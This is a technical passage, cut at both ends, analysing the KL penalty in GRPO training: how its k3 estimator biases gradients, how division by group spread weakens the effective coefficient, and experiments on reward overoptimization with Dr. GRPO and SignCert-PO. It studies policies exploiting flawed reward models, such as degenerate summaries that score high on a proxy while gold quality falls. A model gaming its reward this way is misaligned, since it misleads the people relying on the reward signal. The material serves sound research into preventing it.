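- $k_1$ in the loss has the multiplier 1, whatever the reference policy is. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero, so this "penalty" adds noise and nothing else.
- $k_2$ in the loss has the multiplier $-\log u$ by the chain rule, the same as $k_1$ in the reward.
- $k_3$ in the loss has the multiplier $1-u$, because $\nabla u = -u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.

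The last of these is a good approximation only near $u=1$, where $-\log u \approx 1-u$. Suppose a response can open with "Great" or with something else. The reference policy opens with "Great" 1% of the time, and training against a reward model that scores enthusiastic responses higher has raised this to 50%. The table gives each multiplier and, in the last column, the average downward pull on the log-odds of "Great".

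| Penalty | Multiplier when the policy samples "Great" | Multiplier when it samples another opening | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.15 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.15 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss (GRPO) | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.49 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 2.93 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

At this point the gradient of GRPO's penalty is less than half the correct size. When a token has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, $1-u$ cannot exceed 1, while $-\log u$ keeps growing as the policy drifts further. Liu and colleagues note that this happens often late in RLHF. It also happens to the tokens that make up any habit the policy has learned from its reward model.

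$1-u$ has no limit in the other direction. Suppose the policy reaches 99% "Great". The average pull of $k_3$ in the loss is then 0.98, more than ten times the correct 0.09. But 99% of that pull comes from the other openings, which now carry a multiplier of −98 and together make up only one in a hundred samples. A group of eight responses contains none of them 92% of the time, so the penalty is almost absent from most groups and very large in the rest.

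GRPO's multiplier averages to the gradient of a different divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

GRPO logs an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but its update reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. This second divergence is large when the policy stops producing what the reference policy produced, and is much less sensitive to the policy producing something new. Vojnovic and Yun also derived this result and say it is unclear whether DeepSeek intended it.

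### Old samples and later tokens

GRPO's penalty also differs from the one in the standard objective when the policy takes several updates on one batch. The tokens then come from the older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so a correct average must weight each one by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) observes that GRPO's $k_3$ term lacks this weight.

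DeepSeek has since added it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on a later model, multiplies $k_3$ by $\rho$, and this repairs the gradient even when the samples are fresh. At that moment $\rho$ equals 1, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3) = k_3\nabla\log\pi_\theta + (1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta = -\log u\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

The weight restores the missing half of the gradient. DeepSeek's researchers blame the old version for unstable training. They write that when the policy gave a token a much lower probability than the reference policy did, the unbounded multiplier produced noisy updates that accumulated and degraded the samples. However, *expo* (2026) still defines standard GRPO with $k_3$ in the loss and a fixed coefficient.

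The other gap concerns later tokens, and the weight on each token does not close it. An early token affects how much the rest of the response drifts. Suppose an opening word has a log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of only 0.1 but leads into 200 tokens of boilerplate with log-ratios of 0.05 each. With the penalty in the reward, the opening word's share of the penalty is 10.1, because PPO's advantages count later rewards. With $k_3$ in the loss, its multiplier is 0.095. Yao and colleagues show that a per-token penalty in the loss leaves out this later drift even when every sample is fresh.

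Liu and colleagues proved that $k_2$ in the loss matches $k_1$ in the reward when the whole response is treated as a single action. Code that applies $k_2$ to one token at a time breaks this match because, like $k_3$, it ignores each token's effect on the KL penalty for later tokens.

Yao and colleagues compute the normalized advantage as usual, then subtract from it, at each token, $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. In their main large-model setting, this raised the share of math problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the policy drifted less than with the usual penalties in the loss.

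### Where GRPO comes to rest

Vojnovic and Yun derived the policy that GRPO's objective leads to once training converges. They ignore clipping and, like Liu and colleagues, treat a response as one action. For a fixed prompt, let $P(o)$ be the average normalized advantage of response $o$ when the current policy generates the rest of its group.

At rest, moving a little probability from one response to another must not improve the objective. The reward's push minus the penalty's pull is therefore the same constant $\lambda$ for every response in use:

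$$P(o) - \beta\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi(o)}\Big) = \lambda$$

Multiply by $\pi(o)$ and sum over all responses. Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so the penalty cancels and $\lambda = \mathbb{E}[P]$, the average of $P$ under the policy. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(o) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{1 - \big(P(o) - \mathbb{E}[P]\big)/\beta}$$

This equation has to be solved for $\pi$, because $P$ itself depends on $\pi$. It simplifies slightly because the advantages in a group sum to zero, which makes $\mathbb{E}[P]$ zero at a stationary point.

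The standard RLHF objective, with the raw score $r$ and a true $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ penalty, leads instead to

$$\pi(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

GRPO thus normalizes the raw score, which changes how much a given $\beta$ restrains the policy, and replaces the exponential with a different curve. We can isolate the effect of the curve by defining $z$ as the reward term divided by $\beta$ and comparing the factors by which each formula multiplies the reference probability. The exponential factors still need rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

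| $z$ | GRPO: $1/(1-z)$ | Standard RLHF: $e^{z}$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.7 |

GRPO's curve suppresses low-scoring responses less severely than the exponential does. A normalized advantage can't fall below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, so with DeepSeek's groups of 64 and $\beta = 0.04$, no response should end up with less than about 1/199 of its reference probability. The exponential has no comparable lower bound. In practice, GRPO's bound depends on rare samples with enormous multipliers, so probabilities in a real run may well drop below it.

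For responses that the reward model scores highly, GRPO's curve is steeper and goes to infinity at $z=1$. The denominator must stay positive, so no response in use can score $\beta$ or more above the average in normalized units. This condition pushes the policy toward high reward more than it limits how far the policy can go. If a response beats the average by more than $\beta$, the policy has not converged, and training keeps making that response more likely until the average has nearly caught up with it.

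Vojnovic and Yun solve the case of two possible answers and groups of two. If $\beta = 0.04$ and the reward model scores answer A higher, the trained policy gives A 96% of the time, even if the reference policy gives it only 1% of the time. A's average normalized advantage is then 0.0396, just inside the bound, because the other answer in the group is usually also A, which makes the advantage zero. In very large groups, A's share would be at least 99.8%. The reference policy's strong preference for the other answer hardly matters, and neither does the size of the difference in reward. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, the trained policy therefore gives that answer nearly every time.

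Vojnovic and Yun show that both departures from the standard form can be reversed. Weighting $k_3$ by $\rho$ restores the exponential, and not dividing by the standard deviation restores the raw score, up to a constant factor. *DeepSeek-V3.2* makes both changes, so the algorithm that DeepSeek now calls GRPO is closer to the standard RLHF objective than the version it published in 2024. For general tasks, DeepSeek trains the model against a generative reward model with a separate grading rubric for each prompt.

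### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math with four of these configurations and KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They used RLOO advantages, which are not divided by the group's standard deviation. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at several settings, and at the stable ones the results looked similar to those from training with no penalty.

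With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues point to the bias and variance of its gradient. The "Great" example suggests a more specific cause, that the penalty can start pushing the policy further from the reference. In that example, the average pull of $k_3$ in the reward changes sign, from 0.66 to −0.89, once the policy opens with "Great" 99% of the time.

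Training with $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO, was stable but gave worse results than $k_1$ in the reward. At a coefficient of 0.05, switching to $k_1$ in the reward improved Qwen's accuracy by an average of 6% on math tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues also found that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ was lower during the Qwen runs with $k_3$ in the loss, as the algebra predicts, but they don't think this explains the gap in accuracy.

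A repeat of the comparison used samples from policies several updates old, a common way to speed up large runs. Some of these runs were unstable without a KL penalty, and both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss stabilized them.

Liu and colleagues ran GRPO on math problems, with fresh samples and a large KL coefficient of 0.5. At 7 billion parameters, $k_2$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than $k_3$ did and made the reward less erratic, which fits the weaker pull of $k_3$ on tokens that have become more likely. But the model was less accurate with $k_2$, averaging 29.6% on math benchmarks, compared with 31.4% with $k_3$, 41.8% with $k_1$ in the loss and 41.4% with no penalty.

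So the penalty with the better gradient did better in one set of experiments and slightly worse in the other. The two are hard to compare because Shah and colleagues never tried $k_2$, and Liu and colleagues used a coefficient ten times the one at which Shah and colleagues reported gains. Liu's result may mostly show that a coefficient of 0.5 is too strong for math, where a stronger penalty stops the policy from learning.

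Both teams used a program, not a learned reward model, to check final answers and reward correct ones. Liu and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting. Drifting from the reference policy does little harm under such a reward, and smaller KL coefficients generally gave better results in Shah's runs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* likewise recommends a weak penalty or none for mathematics, but notes that other domains need different strengths.

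These experiments are good evidence about which penalties restrain a policy at all, but poor evidence about how much restraint a chat model needs. In Liu's 7-billion-parameter runs, $k_3$ sometimes earned more reward than $k_2$ in the early and middle stages while drifting further from the reference. Because a program checked the answers, the extra reward mostly reflected real accuracy. With a learned reward model, the same pattern could equally be the start of overoptimization, and researchers would need a gold reward to distinguish it from real improvement.

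## How strong is a given KL coefficient under GRPO?

The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more nat of drift from the reference policy. PPO measures that reward in the reward model's units, while GRPO measures it in standard deviations of the group's scores, so the same $\beta$ can restrain the policy more on some prompts than on others.

### The exchange rate in raw points

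Take one prompt, and suppose the group is large enough that its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ match those of the policy's scores. Ignore clipping and the length factor, and assume that the penalty has the correct gradient, which GRPO's published version does not. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{r(y)-\mu}{\sigma}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

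The mean $\mu$ drops out because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. The bracket on the right is the gradient of the ordinary RLHF objective, with $\beta\sigma$ in place of $\beta$. The factor $1/\sigma$ outside the bracket changes the step size for this prompt but not the balance between reward and penalty. Vojnovic and Yun therefore call $\beta\sigma$ the effective regularization constant.

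With $\beta = 0.04$, the effective coefficient is 0.08 when the spread of scores is 2 points and 0.004 when it is 0.1. At the smaller spread, a gain of 0.004 points offsets the penalty for one nat of KL divergence. If score gaps are Bradley-Terry log-odds, a response that scores 0.004 higher than another would win 50.1% of comparisons with it.

Suppose again that the reward model gives 0.02 extra points for a warm opening line, and that the reference policy writes such a line 1% of the time. Under the standard objective, training multiplies the odds of a warm opening by $e^{0.02/\beta_{\text{eff}}}$, where $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective coefficient. When $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.08, the factor is 1.28, and the trained policy opens warmly 1.3% of the time. When it is 0.004, the factor is 148, and the rate rises to 60%.

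Scores tend to bunch together as the policy concentrates on fewer kinds of response, and Vojnovic and Yun point out that the KL penalty then loses weight relative to the reward. This is a problem with a learned reward model because the penalty is weakest late in training, when the policy may have reached responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. The penalty is strongest at the start, when it is hardly needed because the policy is still close to the reference.

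Adam can't restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because it rescales the sum of their gradients and not each one separately. Mean-centering without division keeps the coefficient at $\beta$ on every prompt, so as scores bunch together, the reward gradient shrinks and the penalty becomes relatively stronger. Dividing by the whole batch's spread gives every prompt in the batch the same effective coefficient, which declines only if scores bunch together across the batch.

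### Where training would settle

An idealized case shows how much drift a given $\beta$ permits. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Suppose also that the penalty is the exact $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over whole responses, the groups are very large, clipping has no effect, the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and training runs until the policy stops changing.

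Without division, the policy settles at $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Multiplying a normal density by an exponential moves its mean, here by $s^2/\beta$, and leaves its standard deviation at $s$. The two policies differ only in how they weight scores, so the divergence between them equals the divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread, which is the squared shift divided by $2s^2$:

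$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{unnormalized}} = \frac{(s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With division, $\beta\sigma$ replaces $\beta$, where $\sigma$ is the trained policy's own spread. That spread is still $s$, so the mean moves by $s/\beta$ and

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{(s/\beta)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{1}{2\beta^2}$$

The reward model's scale no longer affects how far the policy moves from the reference. At $\beta = 0.04$, the policy settles about 312 nats away, with an average score 25 standard deviations above its starting value.

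| Spread of scores, $s$ | Effective coefficient, $\beta\sigma$ | KL with division | KL without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 312 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 312 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 312 | 312 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 312 | 1,250 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores loosens the KL penalty on prompts where that standard deviation is below 1 and tightens it where it is above 1. Division also lets a researcher use the same $\beta$ with different reward models, even if their output ranges differ. Without it, scores ten times as large allow a hundred times the drift at the same $\beta$.

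The figure of 312 nats suggests that a coefficient of 0.04 is unlikely to stop a GRPO run before the researchers end it or the policy runs out of higher-scoring responses to find. The figure is not a forecast of how far the policy will drift, because best-of-n sampling would need roughly $e^{313}$ samples to drift that far, and no real prompt has normally distributed scores out to 25 standard deviations.

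Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, derive a matching result for right-or-wrong rewards. If the starting policy succeeds with probability $p$, the leading term of the divergence is $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$ for raw rewards and $1/2\beta^2$ for normalized ones. These are the formulas above, since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of such a reward. However, Liu, Cao and colleagues measure the divergence in the other direction, from the starting policy to the trained one, and their expansion is accurate only when $\beta$ is large, so their result can't confirm the 312.

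With only two outcomes, a policy can't drift anywhere near 312 nats. If the reference policy gives an answer half the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. Stylistic habits add little KL for the same reason. Increasing the share of responses with a warm opening from 1% to 100% adds at most 4.6 nats if nothing else about the responses changes.

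The two-outcome case also shows the penalty fading as the policy concentrates, which the normal distribution hides because its spread never changes. Suppose the reference policy opens warmly half the time, the warm opening earns 0.02 points, and all other differences in score have disappeared. Without division, a $\beta$ of 0.04 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, and the policy settles at 62% warm openings. With division, the spread is $0.02\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the share of warm openings. The bonus cancels, and a resting point has to satisfy

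$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The right side exceeds the left at every $p$ unless $\beta$ is above about 1.5. At $\beta = 0.04$ there is no equilibrium, and $p$ rises toward 100%.

Vojnovic and Yun show more generally that with the exact penalty, very large groups and a small enough $\beta$, the policy learns to give only the higher-scoring of two answers. Smaller groups do little to prevent this. In groups of two, the exact penalty still lets the odds of that answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 72 billion at $\beta = 0.04$. GRPO's published penalty stops the policy just short of always giving that answer.

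### Subtracting the penalty before normalization

One apparent fix is to subtract the KL penalty from each score first and normalize afterwards. Yao and colleagues work out what happens. Let $D$ be the sum of a response's log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and let $\tilde\sigma$ be the spread of the combined reward $r-\beta D$. The average update becomes

$$\frac{1}{\tilde\sigma}\,\nabla\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

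The reward and the KL penalty are now divided by the same number, so each nat of KL offsets $\beta$ raw reward points, as in PPO, no matter how close together the scores are. Yao and colleagues consider this a distortion because they want to preserve GRPO's implicit objective, which divides only the reward. Someone training against a flawed reward model might well prefer to divide both.

The trouble lies in the divisor. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate $p$, its square is

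$$\tilde\sigma^2 = p(1-p)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,D)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)$$

so changing $\beta$ also changes the scale of every advantage for that prompt. There is a worse problem near the end of training. Yao and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that under the optimal policy for the standard objective, $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has the same value for every response. The combined reward then has no spread at all. As the policy approaches its resting point, $\tilde\sigma$ approaches zero, and normalization blows up whatever small differences remain into full-strength updates. The policy can't settle, because its steps don't shrink as it gets close.

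Yao and colleagues' math runs collapsed at all three model sizes, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and they attribute this to the distorted objective. The vanishing divisor and the groups in which every answer failed may also have contributed. A learned reward model seldom gives answers exactly equal scores, so it would produce few such groups, but the divisor would still shrink near the resting point.

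### Removing the division means retuning the coefficient

Dropping the division by the standard deviation changes the strength of the KL penalty even if $\beta$ stays the same. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) encountered this when using GRPO to train a planner for self-driving cars in simulation. Its rewards came from hand-written rules and lay between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation was at most 0.5. Dividing by it at least doubled every advantage, and $\beta$ had been suited to these larger values. Tang, Kan and colleagues argue that without the division, the KL penalty would dominate and the planner would stop improving.

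They therefore replaced the group's spread with a fixed constant $c = 0.1$ and set $\beta = 0.1$, which gives an effective coefficient of $\beta c = 0.01$ in raw reward units on every driving scene. Dividing by the spread would give an effective coefficient of up to 0.05 for the same $\beta$. The coefficient would be highest on the most dangerous scenes, because a collision or a departure from the road cuts the reward to zero and widens the group's spread. GRPO's division by the spread thus held the planner closest to its old behavior where that behavior was unsafe.

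The pre-trained planner scored 94.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. Standard GRPO lowered this to 93.9, and the version with the fixed constant raised it to 97.3. Changing the divisor altered both the weight of each scene and the balance between reward and penalty, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The rules also described what the researchers wanted, so this is evidence about learning from a sound reward, not about overoptimization.

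Tang and colleagues also write that $c$ has no effect on the optimal policy, but their derivation leaves out the KL term. With the penalty included, $c$ helps determine where the policy settles. They report stable performance for $c$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but also that too small a $\beta$ hurts. With an optimizer like Adam, the product $\beta c$ should be almost all that matters, so it's hard to see how both results could hold over a wide range.

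The same arithmetic affects any comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO. Suppose both use a $\beta$ of 0.04. If the reward model's scores have a spread of 0.1 within each group, removing the division by that spread makes the penalty ten times stronger relative to the reward. If the spread is 2, the penalty becomes half as strong. Removing the division while holding $\beta$ fixed therefore changes both the normalization and the relative strength of the penalty, and either could cause a slower decline in gold reward. A cleaner test would set $\beta$ to zero in both runs, or tune it separately for each and compare the runs at equal KL.

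### Coefficients in use

Hugging Face adopted DeepSeek's original KL coefficient of 0.04 as the default in TRL, its open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The library's manual page for GRPO, *GRPO Trainer*, still lists this default in version 0.14.0.

Hugging Face's GRPO trainer now sets the KL coefficient to zero by default. Hugging Face explains that several recent studies, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, found that the KL term is not essential for GRPO, and that leaving it out has become common practice. A coefficient of zero also saves memory and time because the software doesn't load the reference policy. Liu, Cao and colleagues likewise set it to zero for their GRPO baseline in 2026.

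Between these extremes, Yao and colleagues used 0.01 for their own method. Hugging Face gives DeepSeek-R1's coefficient as 0.001, and its *TRL documentation* suggests the same value in an example recipe for training a reasoning model. The table shows the drift each coefficient would permit in the normal-distribution example.

| Setting | KL coefficient | KL at rest, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original recipe; TRL 0.14.0 default | 0.04 | 312 |
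| Yao and colleagues | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | 500,000 |
| Current TRL default | 0 | no limit |

For a 1,000-token response, 500,000 nats would be 500 nats per token, which is no limit in practice. By this measure, a coefficient of 0.04 was already weak, so the move from 0.04 to zero removed less restraint than it might seem.

The studies behind the new default trained models on problems whose answers a program could check, so their case for dropping the KL penalty doesn't extend to learned reward models. The default still applies when someone plugs a reward model into the current trainer without changing the settings, and the run then divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards and has no KL penalty. The trainer records the KL only when $\beta$ is above zero, so such a run leaves no log of how far the policy drifted. A user who turns on the penalty gets the original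 $k_3$ version unless they also switch on the correction from *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

### Does the penalty prevent overoptimization or postpone it?

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with PPO by training with several coefficients and plotting gold reward against KL. The penalty did not measurably change the gold reward a policy reached at a given KL. Penalized policies only stopped drifting sooner, which they compare to early stopping. At equal KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy rewards, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

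If that holds for GRPO, a penalty only determines where on the curve the policy settles, without making a given amount of drift safer. It prevents overoptimization if the policy settles before the gold reward peaks; otherwise, it only slows the decline. Choosing the coefficient therefore requires an estimate of how much drift the reward model can support. In the stylized model of Aouad and colleagues, 300,000 comparisons support at most about 13 nats. Setting $1/(2\beta^2)$ equal to 13 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.2, five times DeepSeek's original value. This is a rough guide at best, since both calculations assume normally distributed rewards and reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, but it suggests that the usual coefficients are too small to stop a long run before the peak.

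Early stopping also takes less compute than a penalty, because it needs no reference policy during the updates. But it requires some gold reward measurements to determine when to stop, whereas a well-tuned penalty can work without that monitoring. GRPO makes the tuning harder because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a $\beta$ that keeps the policy close to the reference early in training may not do so once the scores within each group are close together.

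*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that how quickly very large errors become rare determines whether a KL penalty can fail no matter how well it is tuned. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy while being no better than it.

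A small calculation shows how. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds $t$ points is $1/t^2$. Errors above a million points then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that writes such a response one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises its average proxy reward by about 1,000 points or more. Its KL is only

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\,\log 0.999 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

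The other 999 of every 1,000 responses are no better or worse than before. Someone tracking only the KL would see almost no drift.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach ever higher true quality. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. This is some evidence against the heavy-tailed failure, but it doesn't rule out overoptimization in general, which Gao and colleagues observed with ordinary reward models. The independence assumption is the weak point, because a reward model that overrates length makes larger errors on longer answers, which may also be worse.

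GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes heavy-tailed reward errors somewhat less dangerous. It caps a lone outlier's advantage, at 2.65 in a group of eight, so an enormous error can offset no more KL penalty than a modest one. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, however, an advantage of 2.65 still offsets the penalty for 66 nats of drift, and making a one-in-a-trillion response likely takes fewer than 28. GRPO's sampling gives better protection, because it can reinforce only responses it samples, and one that rare will almost certainly never appear in a training run. Sampling doesn't protect against common habits with small bonuses. The policy samples them from the first step, adopting them takes only a few nats, and the division makes the penalty weakest relative to the bonus when little else separates the scores.

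## How do proxy and gold scores move under GRPO, and is PPO different?

Under Dr. GRPO, the variant that only subtracts the group mean, the gold reward can rise, peak and then fall while the proxy reward keeps climbing, as Gao and colleagues found with PPO. Researchers have seen the same divergence with standard GRPO but measured it in less detail. The few comparisons between GRPO and algorithms that use a critic give conflicting results about which is safer.

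### Dr. GRPO against a gold model

The most detailed measurements come from Ono and colleagues, who used Gao's gold-model design. They fine-tuned a language model on reference answers, sampled two responses from it for each prompt, and trained a proxy of the same size on the gold model's choices. They trained the policy against this proxy using Dr. GRPO with groups of eight. Every 50 steps, they measured the policy's KL divergence from the starting model and the proxy's accuracy, which is how often it agreed with the gold model about which of two new responses was better.

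The two tasks are TL;DR, which involves writing short summaries of Reddit posts, and AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. The main experiments used Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model served as the gold model for the two smallest policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others.

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on TL;DR, the gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this is roughly 2 nats per token, a very large drift. Beyond that point, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The starting model beat the human-written reference summary 15.7% of the time. Dr. GRPO raised this win rate to a peak of 55.8%, but it fell to 21.0% by the end of training at 2,000 steps.

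The proxy's accuracy fell toward 50%, or chance, as the policy drifted. Over the same period, a growing share of responses had advantages with the wrong sign, as judged by the gold model. One summary from late in training was a string of fragments that began "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl/ situation changed". The gold model gave it a score of −8.56, compared with −0.44 for the human reference.

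The decline was much milder in some settings than in others. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference responses. It includes SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' proposed remedy, which weakens or reverses advantages whose sign is fragile.

| Policy and task | Before training | After Dr. GRPO | After SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
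| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, TL;DR | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before training on AlpacaFarm but improved all four on TL;DR, three of them by a wide margin. These are scores at the end of training, so they don't show whether a policy scored higher earlier and then declined, as the smallest Pythia policy did.

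The amount of preference data had a large effect. With 116,000 comparisons, one per prompt, the smallest Pythia policy finished at 21.0%. With five times as many, it finished at 63.3%, which is more than SignCert-PO achieved with the smaller set. More data did not always help. The policy finished at 55.3% with ten times as many comparisons and 64.1% with twenty times. Ono and colleagues think the proxy was overfitting by then. These larger settings have only one run each.

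Gao and colleagues worried that a gold model might share the proxy's mistakes. To check this, Ono and colleagues re-judged the smallest Pythia policies with Gemma-3-27B, which is from a different model family than their policies, proxies and gold models. The win rates were all lower under Gemma, at 13.3% for Dr. GRPO and 43.7% for SignCert-PO, but the ranking of the methods didn't change.

For the smallest Pythia policy, they tried six KL coefficients from 0 to 0.2 and kept 0.01, which gave the best gold win rate. None of the other five should therefore have ended above 21.0%, whereas stopping at the peak would have given 55.8%. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the remedy. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference but limited how far the gold reward could rise. Gao and colleagues compared a KL penalty to early stopping, but here no tested penalty did as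 well as stopping early. They tested no coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, though, and one in that range might have held the policy near its peak.

Group size made little difference to the Dr. GRPO baseline, which finished at 26.2% with groups of 4, 21.0% with groups of 8 and 23.2% with groups of 16. The result for groups of 8 varied by about 5 points between random seeds. SignCert-PO finished between 54.7% and 60.0%. Group size might matter more for standard GRPO, where the largest possible advantage grows with the group, but these runs can't show that.

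None of these runs divides by the group's standard deviation, even though some of Ono's tables label the baseline "GRPO". The experiments show that a policy can overoptimize badly when advantages are only mean-centered, but not whether adding the division would bring the decline sooner or later.

### How SignCert-PO changes the advantages

SignCert-PO uses the measure of fragility described earlier: $\Delta_i$ is the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of response $i$'s advantage. It picks a threshold $\varepsilon$ and replaces each mean-centered advantage with the worst value that any change of that size could produce:

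$$\tilde A_i = A_i\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_i}\Big) = \operatorname{sign}(A_i)\,\big(|A_i| - \varepsilon\,\|h_i-\bar h\|\big)$$

The second form shows that the method shrinks each advantage by an amount proportional to $\|h_i-\bar h\|$, the distance between the reward model's representation of the response and the group's average. If the advantage is smaller than this amount, its sign reverses.

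Suppose four responses have advantages of 2, 0.1, −0.1 and −2, and we subtract 0.5 from the magnitude of each, which flips the signs of the two small ones. The new advantages are 1.5, −0.4, 0.4 and −1.5. The update still favors the top-scoring response, though less strongly. But it now makes the response that was barely above average less likely and the one that was barely below average more likely.

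The method sets the threshold in each batch so that a fixed share of responses falls below it, then reverses the advantages of those responses. In the best setting for the smallest Pythia policy, that share was 40%.

SignCert-PO also treats small score gaps in the opposite way from GRPO's division. Suppose half the responses in a group have a warm opening line worth 0.02 points and nothing else differs. Mean-centering gives the warm responses an advantage of 0.01, and dividing by the group's spread raises it to 1. If SignCert-PO instead subtracts 0.5, their advantage becomes −0.49, so training discourages the warm opening. It would subtract less if the responses' representations were closer together than usual.

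Ono and colleagues expected the method to catch exploits partly because exploitative responses have unusual representations in the reward model. In a toy problem with eight actions, the two harmful ones had the highest proxy advantages, but their representations were unusual, so the signs of those advantages were fragile. In the language model runs, the distance between representations varied much less than the size of the advantages. A version that used only advantage size reached 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr. GRPO, so most of the gain came from giving less weight to small score gaps. Standard GRPO gives full weight to a group of such gaps, which looks risky if they are the least reliable part of a reward model's output.

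SignCert-PO's final 60.0% is 39 points above Dr. GRPO's endpoint, but only about 4 points above Dr. GRPO's peak. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would require gold measurements during training. SignCert-PO can run without them, but Ono and colleagues used the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts to choose both the KL coefficient and the share of reversed advantages.

The method also failed to help in some cases. On TL;DR with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, it did no better than Dr. GRPO. With twenty times the preference data, the smallest Pythia policy reached 56.1% under the method's best setting, compared with 64.1% under Dr. GRPO.

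### Standard GRPO, with and without the division

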